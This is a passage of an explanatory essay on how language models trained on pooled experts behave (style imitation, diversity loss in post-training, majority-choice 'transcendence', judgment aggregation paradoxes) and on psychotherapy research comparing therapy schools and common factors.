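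With prompting alone, the odds ratio for choosing the machine's passage as closer to the author's style was 0.16, where 1 means no preference. Training on the single author raised it to 8.16, equivalent to winning about 74% of comparisons, and raised the ratio for overall quality from 0.13 to 1.87. A detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written, compared with 3% of those from the single-author models.

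These results don't show that one author's data is better than pooled data. GPT-4o had already learned from an enormous pool of text, so the single-author models resemble the adapted models in the radiotherapy study. Chakrabarty and colleagues also did not further train a model on all 30 authors together. The comparison does show that 20 excerpts were not enough to make a general model write convincingly like one author, although the posterior formula implies that a few distinctive passages should be enough for the model to identify whose work it is continuing.

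Other studies of prompting found similar results. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), software that guesses authorship placed the imitated author among its top five for 28.6% of the emails GPT-4o wrote without examples and 59.7% of those it wrote with five examples. For blogs, the figures were 17.2% and 39.4%. Newer models also have difficulty imitating individuals. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, imitate people's reviews. Most of the output was clearly separate from the human reviews on a measure of textual similarity. An author was easier to imitate when their own reviews resembled one another, but having an unusual style made no reliable difference.

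### What later training does to the variety

Developers of commercial language models first train a base model to imitate pooled text. They usually go on to train it on selected answers, then on people's or other models' preferences between answers, and often by reinforcement learning. These later stages, called post-training, can remove much of the variety that the base model learned.

Preference training can do so even when raters are nearly indifferent. Let r(x, y) be a reward that reflects how much raters like reply y to conversation x. In a common formulation, the ideal result is

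π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. Suppose a base model is equally likely to recommend exposure or slow breathing, and raters prefer the slow-breathing reply 62% of the time. Under the usual model of preferences, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.5. With β at 0.1, a typical setting, the odds become e⁵, or 148 to 1. Patients would almost always get slow breathing because of a mild preference among raters, who need not have known which method works better.

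Measurements on real models suggest that the choice of demonstrations matters at least as much. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested the open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One version, trained on worked solutions from just two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety at that stage alone. Another, trained on a wider range of sources, lost 38% at the same stage. Preference training then removed another 4 points from the first version and 23 from the second. By the end, the versions retained 38% and 34%. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

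The comparison between narrow and broad sources is confounded because the second version started from the first, which had already lost variety by the end of its narrow training. The second version recovered a good part of that variety, which suggests that broad demonstrations can restore some differences, at least until preference training begins.

Losing variety did not always make the answers worse. In story writing, both versions lost about 63% of the base model's variety, yet a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. But the version that learned from two models lost 78% of the variety on prompts about contested values, where answers should reflect differences of opinion.

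A model retains some knowledge of the variety even when it stops producing it. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 survey questions about economics. When the models answered as individual respondents, the base model came closer to the real spread of opinion in every pair. The post-trained models gave much more uniform answers and exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans by about a factor of two. But the post-trained models usually did better when asked to estimate the percentages directly. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training turns a broad range of characters into a single assistant, who then plays the respondent. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that post-training just makes outputs less random.

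*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known evidence of uniformity. The researchers asked 25 models for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between different models' answers was also high, at 0.71 to 0.82.

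Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will look similar even when their ideas differ. In their tests, 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also passed a similarity of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained, but there was no human comparison group. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and found that 80.5% compared it to a river, while the rest included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. That pattern resembles majority choice with a few alternatives left over, and changing the prompt reliably brought out more variety. Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic about fixing the lack of variety after training, but the intervention they tried was switching off the model's written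 reasoning.

A uniform model could be more coherent than its teachers if it always followed one method. Preference training does not guarantee this, because raters often compare single replies and may like exposure in one situation and slow breathing in the next. In the homework example, the odds after three assignments are 64 to 1 in favour of the first school. If the next reply had to follow one of the two schools, a cloned model would stay with the first 98% of the time. If the second school's reply earned 0.5 more reward, again with β at 0.1, the preference-trained model would switch to it 70% of the time. The model could then give different patients almost identical answers to the same prompt and still change methods partway through each patient's treatment.

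## When does the pooled model beat every expert it learned from?

A model that imitates a pool of experts can outperform all of them if it takes their most common action and their mistakes differ. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this effect, worked out conditions for it and demonstrated it with chess models that played better than anyone in their training data. Their explanation covers disagreements caused by mistakes, so it may not apply to experts who disagree because they follow different methods.

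### Copying the pool earns only the average

Suppose k experts face the same situations and contribute equally to the data. If R(π) is the average reward that a policy π earns, a perfect clone π̂ again earns its experts' average:

R(π̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(πᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(πᵢ)

Sampling from the clone can therefore never beat the best expert.

Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model outperforms every one of its experts. Under these assumptions, a model can do so only by departing from the distribution it learned, for example by sampling at a lower temperature. At temperature τ, software typically raises each action's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the experts choose three actions 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, the leading action's share rises to 47% at a temperature of 0.5 and 90% at 0.1. At 0.001 it is practically 100%, which is majority choice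 (the action with the most votes wins, even if it has less than half of them). Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a sufficiently low temperature beats the best expert exactly when majority choice does.

Majority choice can beat a single expert who knows the best action but sometimes picks at random. The best action is still the most common one in the records, so majority choice removes the random errors. Zhang and colleagues call this denoising.

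The pooled model can also beat every expert when each expert is perfect in their own area and guesses elsewhere. With ten experts and 20 possible actions, the right action gets a tenth of the probability from the one specialist, plus a twentieth of the remaining nine-tenths from the guessers, for a total of 14.5%. Each wrong action gets 4.5%. Majority choice is therefore always right, even though nine of the ten experts are guessing. But if two of those nine shared a wrong belief, their action would get 23.5% and the right one only 13.5%.

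### Three experts who are each right 70% of the time

Suppose three therapists answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each answers 70% of them correctly, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, while a clone that sampled from the pool would be right only 70% of the time.

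Five such therapists would give a majority that is right 83.7% of the time, and 11 would give 92.2%. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, which *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) states for n voters who are each right with probability p:

Pₙ = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where the sum runs over every number j of correct voters that forms a majority. When p is above one half, Pₙ approaches 1 as the group grows. When p is below one half, voting makes things worse. Three experts who are each right 40% of the time give a majority that is right 35.2% of the time.

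The 78.4% figure assumes that each therapist always gives the same answer to a given question. If they instead made mistakes at random 30% of the time, the right answer to every question would be the most common one in a large archive, and majority choice would always be correct. Voting among several experts is needed to correct mistakes that a person makes consistently.

It also needs those mistakes to be independent. If all three therapists learned the same misconceptions from the same teacher, their majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each therapist alone. Transcripts from the years when breathing retraining was central to panic treatment would show many therapists making the same choice for the same reason. If that reason was wrong, adding more of those transcripts would not correct the mistake. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that voting among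 language models can lock in wrong answers when the models' errors are highly correlated.

In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) prove a version of the jury theorem that allows for situations that mislead everyone. If people merely tend to be competent on a question, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below 100%.

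### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned to predict the text of a game and never received the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. Each then played 300 games against three settings of the chess program Stockfish.

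At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at roughly 1500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent is expected to score about 93%. The models outplayed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers had Stockfish evaluate moves by the model trained on the weakest players.

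| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average gain of about two percentage points came mostly from large improvements in a few positions. A weak player may play sensibly until one blunder. If players blunder in different ways, no blunder is the most common move, so choosing the most common move avoids them all.

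Earlier chess models had shown the same effect. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that each version of Maia plays above the rating range it was trained on, and compares the 1100 version to a committee of players at that level. The Maia developers' code page, *maia chess*, attributes this to playing "the average move", but chess moves can't be averaged, so this is closer to majority choice than to action averaging.

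The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data had too little diversity. They think a player rated 1000 plays like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not play like an error-prone player rated 2000. In about 3,000 common positions, they found that players' moves varied less in each higher-rated dataset.

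This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Players' moves can vary without their errors being independent, as when they choose between equally good openings. The measure also leaves out most middlegame positions, which occur only once in the data. Since the two successful models both reached about 1500, that level may be close to the limit for a network of this size playing without a board.

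Zhang and colleagues also found that several language models answered reading-comprehension questions better at lower temperatures. This supports denoising in text, but it isn't evidence of transcendence because they did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training data. They stress that denoising removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond its experts' abilities.

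### Experts who know different things

A clone can also beat its experts without voting if the experts face different situations. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes denoising from two other ways a model can do better than its experts. In skill selection, the model learns each subject mainly from the people who know it. In skill generalisation, it combines knowledge that no single expert has in full.

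As an example of selection, suppose one therapist makes the right decision in 90% of panic cases and 50% of grief cases, and another does the reverse. If test cases are evenly divided, each therapist is right 70% of the time. Now suppose each contributes 80% of the transcripts in their stronger subject. A clone sampled at its normal temperature is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time, because it mostly copies the stronger therapist in each subject. If both contributed equally to both subjects, the clone would be right only 70% of the time.

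Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that any two experts, a and b, must meet for the clone to beat both. Let g(a | s) be the probability that an example of situation s came from expert a, and rₐ(s) that expert's expected reward there. The clone's advantage over a is the average of g(b | s)(r_b(s) − rₐ(s)), and its advantage over b is the average of g(a | s)(rₐ(s) − r_b(s)). Both must be positive, so their sum must be too:

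E[(rₐ(s) − r_b(s)) · (g(a | s) − g(b | s))] > 0

On the whole, an expert must contribute more data where they do better than the other expert. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for the clone to beat both. Suppose the first therapist is right 90% of the time in both subjects, and the second is right 50% of the time with panic and 80% with grief. With the same 80:20 split, the condition holds, but the clone is right 82% of the time and the first therapist 90%.

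To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues built a fictional world with about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as where a character died or who governs a place. In the denoising experiment, each simulated expert knew a random share of the facts and had a fixed wrong belief about each remaining fact. The experts wrote paragraphs about the world, and the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, on those paragraphs.

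When trained on 100 experts who each knew a fifth of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly if it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. The result depends on the wrong answers being spread out. If 30 experts had shared a misconception, the model would usually have given their answer instead of the right one.

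Real votes may not follow this pattern. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* combined 20 votes on each of 1,500 clinical cases with over 100 possible diseases, and majority voting improved on the best single model by only 1.8 percentage points. The paper attributes the small gain to votes being spread over too many answers to reach agreement. Having many possible answers therefore helps when only the mistakes scatter, but not when the evidence is too weak for enough voters to agree on the correct answer.

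In the selection experiment, experts knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mainly about what they knew. When there were enough experts and they kept closely enough to their own subjects, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

Generalisation was harder. One expert might know where a character died and another who governs that place, so neither could name the governor of the place where the character died. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on the individual facts and on 80,000 examples that each combined facts known to a single expert. The model correctly answered 34% of questions that combined facts from different experts, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Rephrasing the facts in varied ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%, because each step then required only a fact that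 one of the experts knew.

### When each vote is sensible but the votes conflict

These tests all score each move or answer against a single standard. A course of therapy also includes choices that depend on one another, and experts may differ on them without anyone making a mistake.

Suppose three clinicians are deciding whether to use exposure therapy with a patient with panic disorder. They agree that exposure is appropriate only if fear of bodily sensations keeps the panic going and the patient can tolerate exposure now.

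| | Fear of sensations maintains the panic | Patient can tolerate exposure now | Use exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clinician 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Clinician 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each clinician is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for exposure and a majority also rejects exposure. A policy that answered each question by majority would tell the patient that fear of sensations keeps the panic going and that they are ready to face it, then recommend something other than exposure. Two of the three clinicians agree with each answer, but none would endorse all three answers together.

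*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) analyses this problem, known as the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts, where most judges may find that a contract existed and most may find that the defendant broke it, yet most find the defendant not liable. The conflict can be starker with three premises. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a majority of employees accepts each of three reasons for giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment, yet every employee opposes giving it up.

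The pooled probabilities are coherent, since it is possible for two-thirds of the clinicians to accept each premise and one-third to accept both, as they do here. List (2009) explains in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that a weighted average of coherent probability assignments is always coherent. Contradictions can arise when a policy turns the probabilities into separate verdicts. If a clone sampled each answer in a separate conversation, with no record of the others, its three answers would conflict 48% of the time. Lowering the temperature removed blunders in chess, but at a low temperature these answers would conflict every time.

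### Why a different vote count doesn't help

List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. They consider any rule that turns individual judgments into group judgments, and ask it to meet these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts every combination of fully consistent individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which person holds which judgments.
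- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on people's judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The group's judgments must also be complete, meaning that for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation. They must be consistent and include everything that logically follows from them. No rule can meet all these conditions when the propositions include P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q".

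The clinicians illustrate the proof. Let P and Q be the two premises, so that "P and Q" means using exposure. P, Q and "not both" each have two supporters. By anonymity and systematicity, the rule must treat equally popular propositions alike, so it accepts all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, it must, by completeness, accept "P and Q", since it has rejected "not both". But P follows from "P and Q", and the rule has rejected P. The same argument works for any larger odd number of people. With an even number, a tie between "P and Q" and its negation causes the contradiction.

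The same problem arises with numerical estimates. Dietrich and List describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, which must equal the product of the other two. The median estimates of the first two are €106,000 and 26 million, which imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. The averages conflict too, because those of the first two imply a GDP of €3,090 billion, while the average estimate of GDP is €3,016 billion. Similarly, a policy that separately averaged therapists' session lengths, number of sessions and total hours could produce a timetable whose total hours don't equal the number of sessions times their length. Dietrich and List prove a related impossibility theorem for a wide range of such linked questions.

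More experts can remove the contradictions, but only under strict conditions. If clinicians judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right about every question, including the conclusion, the majority answers converge on the truth as the group grows, and so become consistent. But suppose both premises are true and each clinician has a separate 70% chance of recognising each one. Each clinician then has only a 49% chance of accepting both and recommending exposure, so the condition fails for the conclusion. A group of three produces the contradiction 13% of the time. If the chance of recognising each premise is 60%, a group of 101 produces it about 96% of the time.

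A larger sample doesn't help when clinicians differ because of their training. If a third of the profession reasons like each clinician in the table, a bigger archive only gives a more precise estimate of those proportions.

### Ways out, and what each costs

A group can avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping one of its conditions, and several of these options correspond to ways of training or running a model.

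One way to keep the group's judgments consistent is to restrict whose judgments count. Majority voting is consistent if people can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The person in the middle then agrees with every majority, so the group ends up with that person's consistent views. The three clinicians can't be lined up this way. Demonstrations from a single school might come closer, but using only those would exclude the other schools. Giving one person authority over every question also ensures consistency if that person is consistent, and a policy that copies one expert throughout does much the same.

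Another solution is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion. The group then recommends exposure, which two of the three clinicians oppose. The group also has to agree on which judgments are premises. If it instead votes on the first premise and on exposure, it must conclude that the patient can't tolerate exposure, although two clinicians think otherwise. List points out that such rules depend on the order of the questions and let people manipulate the result by misreporting their views. Manipulation matters less for recorded demonstrations, since therapists treating patients usually aren't trying to influence a future model.

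The group could also require a majority of more than two-thirds, which guarantees consistency when there are three linked propositions. The clinicians' majorities are exactly two-thirds, so they would not settle any of the three. A model could similarly tell the patient that experts disagree, which is honest but leaves the treatment undecided.

Distance-based rules select the consistent set of answers with the fewest total disagreements with the experts. In the example, each clinician's own set has four disagreements, and rejecting everything has five. The three clinicians' sets therefore tie, and the group would still have to pick one.

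### Voting on answers or on plans

A language model that writes all its judgments in one reply can keep them consistent, unlike the separate votes in the table, because each answer depends on the ones before it. But its conclusion can then depend on which question comes first. Suppose 40% of clinicians reason like Clinician 1, and 30% like each of the others. At low temperature, a model that starts with the premises answers yes to the first, because 70% of clinicians accept it. Of those clinicians, 57% also accept the second, so the model answers yes again and recommends exposure. If it starts with the recommendation, it advises against exposure, because 60% of clinicians do, and then gives reasons that fit, so this reply is coherent too.

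The order matters even within a chess move, because the models that Zhang and colleagues trained write one character at a time. Suppose 35% of players open with e4, 20% with d4, 25% with Nf3 and 20% with Nc3. The most common first character is N, at 45%, so at low temperature the model plays Nf3, although e4 is the most common move.

Voting on complete sets of judgments, which Dietrich and List call the global plurality rule, would remove this dependence on order. The result is always consistent because the winning set belongs to a real person. In the last clinical example, the rule selects Clinician 1's judgments and therefore exposure, although 60% of clinicians oppose exposure. The rule also works only if some clinicians give the same set, but no two courses of therapy are identical, so a vote on whole transcripts would have no winner. A developer would first have to group the transcripts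 by method, or ask for an assessment and a plan before the model begins treatment.

Pooling can cancel independent errors when the right answer doesn't depend on the therapist's school. For example, a vote among independent observers on whether a patient's breathing is irregular could be more accurate than any one of them. But pooling doesn't make linked choices consistent. The explanation of panic, the exercise and the homework depend on one another, so a policy needs to choose them together. Even if it does, the most common plan may not be the one that helps patients most.

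## Do therapy schools differ in what they do and in what they achieve?

Therapists from rival schools do many of the same things in sessions, and on average their patients improve by similar amounts. The transcripts used to train a model would therefore overlap more than the schools' theories do. Whether a blend of the schools would work as well as each one alone depends on why their outcomes are similar, which researchers have debated since the 1930s.

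### What therapists do in recorded sessions

Tschuschke, Crameri and colleagues (2014), in *The role of therapists' treatment adherence, professional experience, therapeutic alliance*, analysed 262 taped sessions from 81 courses of therapy in Switzerland. The 30 therapists came from eight schools, including psychoanalysis, Gestalt therapy, transactional analysis and several therapies that work through the body or art. The therapists treated their patients as they normally would.

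Each school first described 6 to 12 techniques that it considered its own. The researchers added techniques from schools outside the study, such as CBT, and 25 that they expected to find in any therapy, for a total of 100. Raters who didn't know the therapist's school then listened to whole sessions and matched each thing the therapist did to one technique on the list. A session usually contained 30 to 60 of these interventions.

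| Type of intervention | Lowest average for a school | Highest average for a school |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the therapist's own school | 4.2% | 27.8% |
| Common to all therapies | 49.6% | 72.9% |
| Specific to another school | 15.9% | 26.9% |

In at least one school, therapists used techniques from other schools far more than their own. Therapists within a school differed in how much they used its techniques about as much as therapists from different schools did. One therapist used only the school's own techniques in one session and none of them in another with the same patient. More experienced therapists used fewer of their school's techniques and more of those shared across schools, but they and beginners both took about 20% of their techniques from other schools.

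These percentages depend on which techniques were listed. A school that sees its method as a way of listening may not be able to capture it in a dozen techniques, and the raters agreed only moderately. Even so, the study gives reason not to treat a therapist's label as a description of the transcript.

Interviews also suggest that therapists mix schools in practice. Behan (2022) spoke to six experienced therapists for *Do clients train therapists to become eclectic and use the common factors?*, each of whom identified with a single school. All six said they had gradually come to mix approaches in response to their patients, without having planned to. Behan also cites a survey in which even therapists who called themselves purely cognitive-behavioural, psychodynamic or humanistic reported using more techniques from outside their school than from within it.

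A model could still learn to tell some schools apart. Suppose therapists from one school use its signature techniques for 15% of their interventions, and therapists from another use those techniques for 3% of theirs. By the posterior formula, each signature technique in a transcript multiplies the odds in favour of the first school by 5, so three of them turn even odds into 125 to 1. Techniques common to both schools barely change the odds. But if the first school's therapists used its signature techniques only 4.2% of the time, three would turn even odds into less than 3 to 1. A model would then have little basis for keeping to that school's method, because the school's own therapists hardly keep to it.

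Patients in the Swiss study improved by 0.61 to 1.12 standard deviations, depending on the measure. Neither the therapist's school nor adherence, meaning how much the therapist used the school's own techniques, significantly predicted improvement. Greater adherence was associated with less improvement, but the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). Only 58 to 61 of the 81 patients had complete results on each measure, and just four of the 81 were in psychoanalysis, so the study could have missed small or moderate differences between schools.

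Tschuschke and colleagues also invited behavioural, client-centred and systemic therapists, who declined to take part. The study therefore leaves out the treatments with the most trial evidence.

### When interpersonal therapy resembled CBT

Treatments should be more distinct in clinical trials, because therapists follow manuals and supervisors check recordings. Ablon and Jones (2002), in *Validity of Controlled Clinical Trials of Psychotherapy*, tested this using sessions from a large American depression trial that randomly assigned patients to CBT, interpersonal therapy, an antidepressant or a placebo pill. Patients improved in all four groups, and the two psychotherapies were about equally effective.

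Ablon and Jones asked 10 experts in CBT and 11 in interpersonal therapy to describe an ideal course of their treatment by rating 100 statements about what happens between therapist and patient. The two panels produced clearly different ideals. Other judges, who didn't know which treatment they were reading, used the same statements to describe 128 transcripts from 64 patients. The table shows the average correlation between the transcripts and each ideal.

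| Treatment the patient received | Match with ideal CBT | Match with ideal interpersonal therapy |
|---|---|---|
| CBT | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Interpersonal therapy | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The interpersonal therapy sessions were closer to the experts' ideal of CBT than to their ideal of interpersonal therapy. They were almost as close to ideal CBT as the CBT sessions were.

Resemblance to ideal CBT also correlated with improvement more consistently than resemblance to ideal interpersonal therapy did. Resemblance to ideal CBT correlated with better results on all six outcome measures among patients in CBT and on five among patients in interpersonal therapy. Resemblance to ideal interpersonal therapy correlated with better results on two measures in the CBT group and three in the interpersonal therapy group.

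The statements described patients as well as therapists, so it doesn't follow that CBT techniques helped both groups. In earlier work on the same trial, Ablon and Jones found that most of the statements that predicted improvement were about the patient, such as having a positive sense of self and admiring the therapist. Patients who were already recovering may have made their sessions look more like the ideal.

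The statements also mostly left out the subject of the conversation. A CBT therapist might teach a patient not to expect catastrophe, while an interpersonal therapist might teach the patient to get on better with colleagues. Both therapists are coaching the patient and encouraging practice in daily life, so their sessions would get similar ratings. In another study of the trial, ratings of the therapists' specific techniques reliably distinguished the treatments. A language model learns from the words, so it would pick up the difference in subject matter that the statements missed.

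Few developers could train on such sessions. According to *When ELIZA meets therapists*, transcripts from randomised trials of psychotherapy are rarely available. Developers are more likely to use everyday sessions, where nobody enforces a manual.

### The case for common factors

In 1936, the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig pointed out that psychoanalysis, Christian Science and an early treatment called persuasion therapy could all cite successes, although their explanations contradicted one another. He argued that the successes must come from something the treatments shared, such as a coherent theory that helped patients make sense of themselves, the therapist's personality, or the release of emotion. Sanders (2026) notes in *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel* that Rosenzweig assumed for the sake of argument that the treatments were equally successful, and had little data to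 support this.

Rosenzweig's paper opened with the Dodo's ruling on a race in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*: "Everybody has won, and all must have prizes." In 1975, Luborsky and colleagues applied the line to the results of comparative trials. Few of the trials had found a significant difference between therapies, so they concluded that the therapies worked about equally well. They thought the most likely explanation was that every therapy offers a helping relationship.

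Researchers now use the term "common factors" for what effective therapies share. Castonguay (1993), in *"Common factors" and "nonspecific variables"*, argues that the term should include shared techniques as well as warmth. The paper's example is rewarding some kinds of behaviour and not others, which researchers have measured in humanistic, psychodynamic and behavioural therapy. Ablon and Jones similarly suggest that the supposedly nonspecific benefits of therapy may be the specific effects of processes that several schools use.

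#### Comparative trials

Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997), in *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies*, put the Dodo's verdict to a statistical test. They included only direct comparisons between treatments that therapists would seriously offer, which excluded the token therapies that some trials use as controls. For each comparison i, they calculated an effect size dᵢ, the difference in average outcome divided by the standard deviation among patients. Its sign depends only on which treatment comes first, so they assigned signs at random. This forced the average close to zero, and they then checked whether the effects were more spread out than chance would produce. The usual statistic is

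Q = Σ wᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)²

where wᵢ is the precision of each comparison and d̄ is the weighted average. If no treatment is truly better than any other, Q should be close to the number of comparisons minus one. Wampold and colleagues found no more spread than that.

They also averaged the differences without their signs and got 0.21. This is an upper limit because chance differences no longer cancel out. If two identical treatments each had 32 patients, the unsigned difference between them would average 0.20 by chance alone.

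Sanders did a new meta-analysis of head-to-head trials of people with diagnosed disorders. CBT did better than other families of therapy by 0.15 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.23). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen CBT patient would do better than a randomly chosen patient in another therapy 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the therapies were equally effective.

Two treatments from the same family, such as two versions of CBT, also differed in their results almost as much as two from different families. The average absolute difference was 0.24 within families and 0.28 between them, and the gap between those figures was not statistically significant.

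*Efficacy of psychotherapies for mental disorders* (Cuijpers, 2026) summarises meta-analyses of more than 1,000 trials and reports no evidence, for most disorders, that CBT works better than other therapies. *Efficacy and moderators of cognitive behavioural therapy versus interpersonal psychotherapy* cites a meta-analysis of nine trials in depression that found a difference of 0.00 between the two treatments, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.12. Ablon and Jones found these two treatments hard to tell apart, so the equal results may partly reflect therapists doing similar things under different names.

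#### Component studies

If a technique is essential, treatments that leave it out should do worse. *Dismantling Psychological Interventions for Youth with Complex Trauma* compared treatments that combine different components. In its analysis of post-traumatic symptoms, which included 39 studies, six treatments beat inactive controls, with effect sizes from 0.79 to 1.68. None of the six was significantly better than the others. This supports the common-factors view only weakly, because the treatments could have differed a great deal without the analysis detecting it. The largest effect had an interval from 0.32 to 3.04.

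In Pompoli and colleagues' analysis of panic treatments, by contrast, the choice of components seemed to matter a great deal, though the estimates were also imprecise.

#### The working alliance

The working alliance is the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on what they are trying to do. Polipo and colleagues note that studies have consistently linked a better alliance and greater empathy with better results in all kinds of therapy. In Wampold's model, therapy works through this relationship, through a believable explanation, and by getting patients to do things that are good for them.

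A link between alliance and outcome doesn't show that the alliance caused the improvement. In the Swiss study, patients with more severe problems rated the alliance lower, so part of the link found in other studies may reflect how ill patients were at the start. When Tschuschke and colleagues controlled for severity and other factors, the alliance did not significantly predict outcome, although this test used the same small sample as their others.

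#### Differences between therapists

Some therapists get better results than others, whatever their school. Lutz, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *From Theory to Practice*, attribute 5% to 8% of the variation in outcomes to the therapist. About one therapist in eight does significantly better than average, and one in nine does significantly worse. The differences between therapists are larger with more distressed patients.

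To compare this with the difference between schools, suppose two equally large groups of patients have average outcomes that differ by d standard deviations. The treatment then accounts for d²/(d² + 4) of the variation in outcomes. CBT's lead of 0.15 accounts for about 0.6%, compared with 5% to 8% for therapists. At that share, a therapist who is one standard deviation more effective than average gets results 0.22 to 0.28 standard deviations better than an average therapist's. On these figures, a patient has more to gain from finding a good therapist than from choosing the right school.

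The comparison uses an average across disorders, though, and one treatment may have a much larger lead for a particular problem.

### The case for specific treatments

Therapies that seem equally effective on average may not work equally well for a particular disorder. Sanders illustrates this with an example adapted from Leykin and DeRubeis. Steroids and antipsychotics might look equally effective if researchers pooled every illness, but that wouldn't mean a patient with schizophrenia could take either.

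The strongest candidate for a real difference between therapies is in treating anxiety disorders. Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, re-examined 50 studies that compared humanistic therapies with other kinds. At the end of treatment, the other therapies led by about 0.56 in studies of anxiety disorders and 0.16 in the rest. CBT was ahead of humanistic therapy by about 0.28, while the few other therapies compared with it were, if anything, behind. These analyses were exploratory and tested many possible influences, so some of the results could be due to chance.

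Behan, who is sympathetic to common factors, also accepts that exposure-based treatments have a slight advantage for problems such as phobias. This fits the panic research, in which intensive exposure reduced fear more than low-dose exposure did.

Sanders found a similar pattern across disorders. The average unsigned difference between therapies on the main symptoms at the end of treatment was 0.18 for depression, 0.29 for anxiety disorders and 0.35 for trauma-related disorders. Trial size may explain part of this pattern, because smaller trials produce larger differences by chance.

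Later studies have also contradicted the 1997 result. In a 2014 update that Sanders describes, Marcus and colleagues used the same test on patients from clinical populations. On the main symptoms, Q was 107.5, while chance alone would give about 49, so 54% of the spread, (107.5 − 49)/107.5, reflected real differences between treatments. Sanders' own analysis also found significant differences. The earlier test may have missed them partly because, according to its critics, most of its comparisons were between two forms of CBT.

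Sanders also lists 53 meta-analyses of direct comparisons published since 1997. About 55% reject the Dodo's verdict, a third support it and the rest are mixed. But this tally has the same weakness as the one by Luborsky and colleagues, because it gives a small, imprecise analysis as much weight as a large one.

#### Trials too small to find a difference

With 32 patients in each group, a trial has only about a 13% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2. To have an 80% chance, it would need about 390 in each group. A count of trials without significant differences, like the one in 1975, may therefore mostly reflect how small the trials were. A difference of 0.2 would still matter to a health service because, by Sanders' conversion, one more patient would do well for every nine given the better treatment instead of the worse one.

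To show that two treatments are equivalent, researchers have to rule out differences above a limit they have chosen. *Psychodynamic treatments taking an embodied perspective and their effect on depressive symptomatology* did this for body-focused psychodynamic therapies and CBT, using four trials with 592 patients. The results differed by 0.08, and the analysis ruled out a difference as large as 0.24. This is useful evidence, but the limit is larger than CBT's average lead of 0.15.

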